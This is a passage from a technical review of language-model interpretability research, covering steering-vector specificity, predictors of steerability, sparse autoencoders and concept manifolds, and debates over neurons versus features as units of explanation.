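An intervention can also keep the output fluent and raise accuracy without doing what researchers think it does. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested a small Llama model on whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model correctly accepted that if Alice is Bob's friend then Bob is Alice's friend, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob then Alice is married to Alice, and it recognised none of the 4,957 contradictions.

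The researchers built a steering vector from the average difference between successes and failures and added it near the end of the network. When they applied it only to the contradiction questions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, but this did not show that they had repaired the model's ability to reason. When they applied the same vector to 500 questions of the kind the model already handled, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called 298 valid inferences contradictions.

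The way they built the vector explains why. The model succeeded almost only on questions whose correct label was "entailment", so the difference between success and failure was mostly the difference between two labels. Three further checks agree:

- Adding a constant to the logits of the labels had the same effect as steering on three other reasoning benchmarks, with identical accuracy on each.
- Steering only at the final label gave the full improvement.
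- Steering only during the written reasoning gave none.

The results for weaker steering are less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores contradictions without damaging the other rules, but their table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. The evidence that steering merely changes the label is solid at 1.5, the strength they used in the main test.

### Predicting when steering will work

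Some steering vectors barely work, and the geometry of the activations helps predict which ones. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Each question had a desired and an undesired answer, and they defined steerability as how much the logit gap between the two grows per unit of steering.

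Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

Here μ is the difference between the two average activations, which is also the steering vector. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 2, the ratio is 4/(2 + 2) = 1. Doubling the distance raises the ratio to 4.

Across all models and datasets, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. Controlling for the dataset or the layer lowered the correlation only to 0.74. Some of the correlation could come from the length of μ, because a longer vector has a stronger effect. But the average alignment between μ and the individual pairs of examples, which ignores the length of μ, predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 in the six models. The intrinsic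 dimension of the differences was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what SNR measures using artificial activations made from overlapping features, with one known direction separating the two groups. SNR correlated strongly with how closely the estimated vector matched the true direction (0.91), more weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33), and hardly at all with how much the features overlapped. Steering may therefore fail mainly because the examples don't isolate the right direction.

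These results are correlational, and all the questions were multiple choice. A high SNR also doesn't show what a vector represents, because a vector that only switches between two answer labels could separate its examples perfectly and steer very well.

### Controls for a convincing study

The controls a study needs depend on what it claims. It needs the first two rows below to claim that a shape exists, and most of the others as well to claim that the model computes with the shape, including a test that can distinguish between rival methods. For example, the patches that distinguished sums of 3 from sums of 15 showed that Llama's calendar circle doesn't perform the addition.

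| Control | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|
| Shuffled words, nonsense categories and untrained weights | The analysis produces the shape from any data |
| Separate samples for related categories, with unseen words for the test | Overlapping word lists produce the angles |
| Vectors built only from word counts | Researchers infer a special mechanism from a pattern that text statistics already explain |
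| Evidence that the patched direction varies and affects the output in ordinary runs | The patch opens a dormant path |
| A type of map fixed in advance, tested on new inputs and on a random network | The map itself supplies the algorithm |
| Comparison of the changed activations with those from real text | The model is reacting to a state it never normally enters |
| Equal pushes along random directions and along other directions the model uses | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
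| Fluency and accuracy on unrelated tasks | The target score rises while the model breaks down |
| Related questions the model already answers correctly, and a constant added to the answer's logit | The intervention only favours one label |
| A case where two proposed methods predict different answers | The model represents the shape but computes the answer another way |

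## Neurons, sparse features or curved shapes as the unit of explanation

Researchers who agree that Llama-3.1-8B represents the weekdays in a circle can still disagree about whether the model is best explained by the circle itself, the sparse features that cover it, or the neurons that help produce it. The camps overlap, since three Goodfire researchers co-wrote both a paper arguing for curved shapes and one arguing for neurons.

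### How sparse features break up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, make the most detailed case for curved shapes. They describe an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

The representation of a sentence about a cold Monday in 1987 would be the sum of a point on a temperature curve, a point on a weekday circle and a point on a curve of years. If every manifold is a straight ray, this description becomes the linear representation hypothesis.

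A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can cover a manifold in three ways. Suppose the weekday circle has radius 1 and its centre at (1, 1), with Monday at an angle of 0°.

- **Capture:** two features, one for each axis, represent all seven days. Monday has the strengths (2, 1) and Thursday has (0.10, 1.43).
- **Shattering:** each day has its own feature, and only one is active at a time.
- **Dilution:** many features each cover part of the circle and overlap, so the SAE uses more of them than the two dimensions require.

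Capture represents the whole circle with two features, but neither feature means anything by itself. Shattering gives features that are easy to label, but the labels don't show that Sunday is next to Monday. The sparsity penalty favours shattering in this example because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE can capture a shape if it reconstructs activations well and its directions are close enough to perpendicular. For a shape that occupies k dimensions, the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active features, but a real SAE's encoder is much simpler.

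They tested this on artificial vectors with 128 entries. They built 48 shapes, six each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each vector was the sum of points from four shapes, and each SAE had 512 features. Unrelated shapes shared features when the SAE could use very few at once, and each shape was spread across redundant features when it could use many.

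An intermediate number of active features worked best, but the exact number depends on the measure. Capture scores peaked at about four active features, while features formed the clearest groups at 8 to 16. The higher range fits the theory better, because four of these shapes occupy about ten dimensions on average. The test may also be easier than one on a language model, since the 48 shapes together need only 126 of the 128 dimensions and could in principle fit without overlapping.

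Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution in five types of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that reconstructing a concept such as age, colour or temperature took many more features than the concept's shape has dimensions. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others indicated the decade. For temperature, there was a feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other.

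The strongest reason to prefer curved shapes as the unit of explanation comes from a comparison between sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Different SAEs learned different directions, but on inputs from a single manifold, their features encoded position on it in very similar ways. The features therefore depend partly on which SAE is used, and the shape much less so.

In steering experiments, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the output changed smoothly. This shows that an activation's position affects the output, but not that a curve predicts the effect better than a group of features would.

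### Recovering a shape from its fragments

If an SAE splits a manifold across many features, researchers can try to put the features back together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record only whether each feature is active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1), and fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here h_i accounts for how often feature i is active, and J_ij measures whether features i and j tend to be active together, controlling for the other features. Under capture, the features of one shape are active together, so J is positive. Under shattering, the Tuesday feature is inactive whenever the Monday feature is active, so J is strongly negative. Dilution produces both positive and negative values of J. The method groups features linked by a strong J of either sign, then examines the shape each group forms.

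Engels and colleagues grouped features by the angle between their directions. This method can fail because two features that cover different parts of the same circle may point in very different directions. In a test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, the Ising model separated the concepts much better than angles did. The test was small, and the researchers used labels to choose the nine features.

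Without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This is promising, but the researchers didn't include it in the five concepts they steered. They describe the approach as a workaround until someone develops a method for finding shapes directly.

### The case for sparse features

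The large practical advantage of sparse features is that researchers don't need to know what they are looking for. To draw a curve through the weekdays, someone must first decide that weekdays matter. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle through sparse features, and the team that studied line breaking made little progress until it used them. The Ising method also starts from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its developers acknowledge that an SAE with low reconstruction error preserves the geometry, even if it divides that geometry awkwardly.

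Other methods narrow this gap from the opposite side. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, which Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compares several possible shapes for the same concept. It works as follows:

1. Label each activation x with a value y. For dates, y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December.
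2. Choose a shape, which determines the ideal distance d between any two values. On a line, the first and last days of the year are 1 apart. On a circle, they are almost in the same place.
3. Find the linear map W into three dimensions that minimises Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖² − d(y_i, y_j)²)².
4. Measure how well the distances match on new examples, and repeat for the other shapes.

The researchers tried seven shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters. Their prompts described three people and asked, for example, who had taken a bus first. Across more than 60,000 fitted shapes, the best fit was usually consistent between models and made sense for the concept. It also changed when the prompt gave the same facts but asked a different question. But the scores for competing shapes were often close, and the method can't find a shape that isn't on the list.

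Adding noise to the subspace of the fitted shape made the models worse at answering, while the same noise in random subspaces had little effect. The models therefore depend on information in that subspace. The test doesn't show that they depend on the circular arrangement, because noise would also damage that information if it were arranged along a line.

Neural chunking looks for recurring patterns of activity across many neurons. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov.) The first, for small networks, turns each neuron's activity into a symbol and looks for frequent sequences. The second averages the activity across all occurrences of a known word, such as "cheese", and keeps only the neurons whose activity stays near that average. The third needs no labels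 and learns a dictionary of patterns such that each activation closely matches one entry.

The researchers tested causation in a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The network had learned that A, B, C and D appear in that order among repeated Es. When the researchers inserted the hidden state for B and gave the network C as its next input, it predicted D. They also report that inserting the extracted patterns into language models changes whether the models write about the matching concepts.

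The hidden-state test replaced the network's whole memory, so it doesn't show that chunks are the best way to divide that memory. The version without labels also matches each activation to only one pattern, whereas an SAE can represent several concepts at once. For weekdays, this version would most naturally produce seven separate patterns, which is close to shattering.

All of these methods can find meaningless structure. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They note that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

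### Small circuits made of neurons

Neurons have an advantage over sparse features and curved shapes because they are already part of the model. An SAE only approximates the activations, and its errors can contain information the model uses. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too numerous and too hard to interpret, but several papers from 2026 challenge that view.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. (This is a separate paper from the one about inferred intervals between months.) In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the next word should be "have" rather than "has". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. The score is

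faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, and ∅ is the model with all the neurons ablated. If these three versions give 5, 4.8 and 1, the faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, so a circuit of neurons can be as small as a circuit of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons:

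- They used the output of the MLP, which mixes the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. Circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the mixed outputs.
- They used a noisier method to estimate each neuron's effect. A newer method closed the remaining gap and needed one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

The grammar sentences followed four simple templates, which may favour small circuits. But Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for a task in which the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

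### What a neuron contributes

A small circuit is only useful if researchers can interpret its parts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier work focused too much on what activates a neuron and too little on what the neuron does. Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector w and adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation.

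A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can leave out its effect on the output. One neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B is active in two prompts that seem unrelated, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

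Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

The 1% figure doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing, because the "John" neuron would also pass this test. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes as approximate. The lens showed no numbers while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting characters to decide where to break lines, so it may miss what a neuron contributes to a count or an angle.

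In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

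In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that superposition never explained the best-known neurons with several meanings. Much of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image model in which he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model stored the car this way so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

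He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained model. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons that were more general, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

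His alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning grows in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

A neuron can also seem to have several meanings because it represents a single concept that people don't recognise. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that is more active when a system is warmer and when two gases mix. These seem unrelated to someone who doesn't think of entropy, which increases in both cases.

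Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and says the numbers depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job. The image results are stronger evidence, because he changed the architecture and the neurons became easier to interpret.

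*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches the opposite conclusion for AlexNet, another old image model, where principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. This result is consistent with Cammarata's view that flaws in early architectures caused the problem, but it shows that neurons aren't a good basis for every network.

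### A small share can still be many neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

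inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
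| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 200-neuron circuit is consistent with these numbers because it explains only one choice between two verbs, whereas predicting a token involves everything the model knows about the context. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for each token, so an explanation would still need to summarise them. The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that safety researchers most need to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations, which ordinary text may not reveal.

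Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because the residual stream has to compress more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each share a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Her view could reconcile some of these results, because neurons could be clear units of computation even if researchers still need SAEs or shapes to describe the residual stream's contents.

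### A shape of its own or a summary of neurons

For calendar sums in Llama-3.1-8B, the descriptions in terms of neurons and circles are both at least partly correct. The 28 addition neurons each contribute a vector, and these vectors add up to positions on circles. The disagreement is about whether later layers respond to the position or to other details of the neurons' contributions.

An experiment could produce the same position with different neurons and check whether the model's answer changes. Suppose the output of neuron A points at 0° on the circle, B at 90° and C at 45°. Setting A and B to 1 gives the point (1, 1), and so does setting C alone to 1.41. The two interventions would usually differ outside the plane of the circle, because each neuron's output has other components. If the model still gives the same answer for many such combinations, the position is a variable that the model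 uses, whichever neurons produce it. If the answers differ, the circle leaves out something that affects them.

Existing results suggest that the explanation may leave something out. When Feucht and colleagues steered the angles directly, they had to place the points ten times as far from the centre as usual. But this isn't the same test, because they changed the angles without using the neurons.

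### What a shape adds to a circuit diagram

Researchers could calculate the result of any intervention from a complete circuit diagram with every weight. Real diagrams are partial, so a geometric description can add to them. A diagram of Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaking shows which features interact on a particular prompt. In the geometric description, an attention head rotates the curve of character counts against the curve of line widths. The simplest form of this description predicts that a count of 42 matches a width of 50 as closely as a count of 62 matches a width of 70, even if nobody has examined the second pair.

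To test this, researchers could build a feature diagram, a neuron diagram and a geometric model from the same limited set of count and width pairs, then compare how well each predicts the effect of inserting pairs outside that set. The models should have similar numbers of adjustable values, so that none predicts better just because it is more flexible. Steering experiments so far have mostly compared a curve with a straight line, which is a much weaker alternative than a circuit of features or neurons.

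Separate features may explain some concepts better than curved shapes do. *Spokes, not a Ring* found that in an early layer, the output switches quickly from one weekday to the next. Seven separate day features would have predicted this better than a smooth circle, which suggests that points between days should have intermediate meanings. A curve is more likely to suit character counts, where neighbouring values blend into each other.

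### Finding a shape that nobody has named

The 48 artificial shapes fairly tested unsupervised discovery, but outside a language model. Jerpelea's planted ring suggests how to run such a test inside one. One team could write several hidden variables into a model's training text, some with values arranged in a ring, some along a line and some in no order. A second team would receive only the trained model and search it using grouped SAE features, neural chunking and neuron descriptions.

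The second team should be scored on whether it finds the right variables, with their values in the right order, and whether moving activations along a recovered shape changes the text as the planted variable would. Tests on the unordered variable and on an untrained copy of the model would expose methods that find curves even where there are none. If grouping features recovered the ring without imposing an order on the unordered values, researchers could find a variable's shape without knowing the variable in advance.
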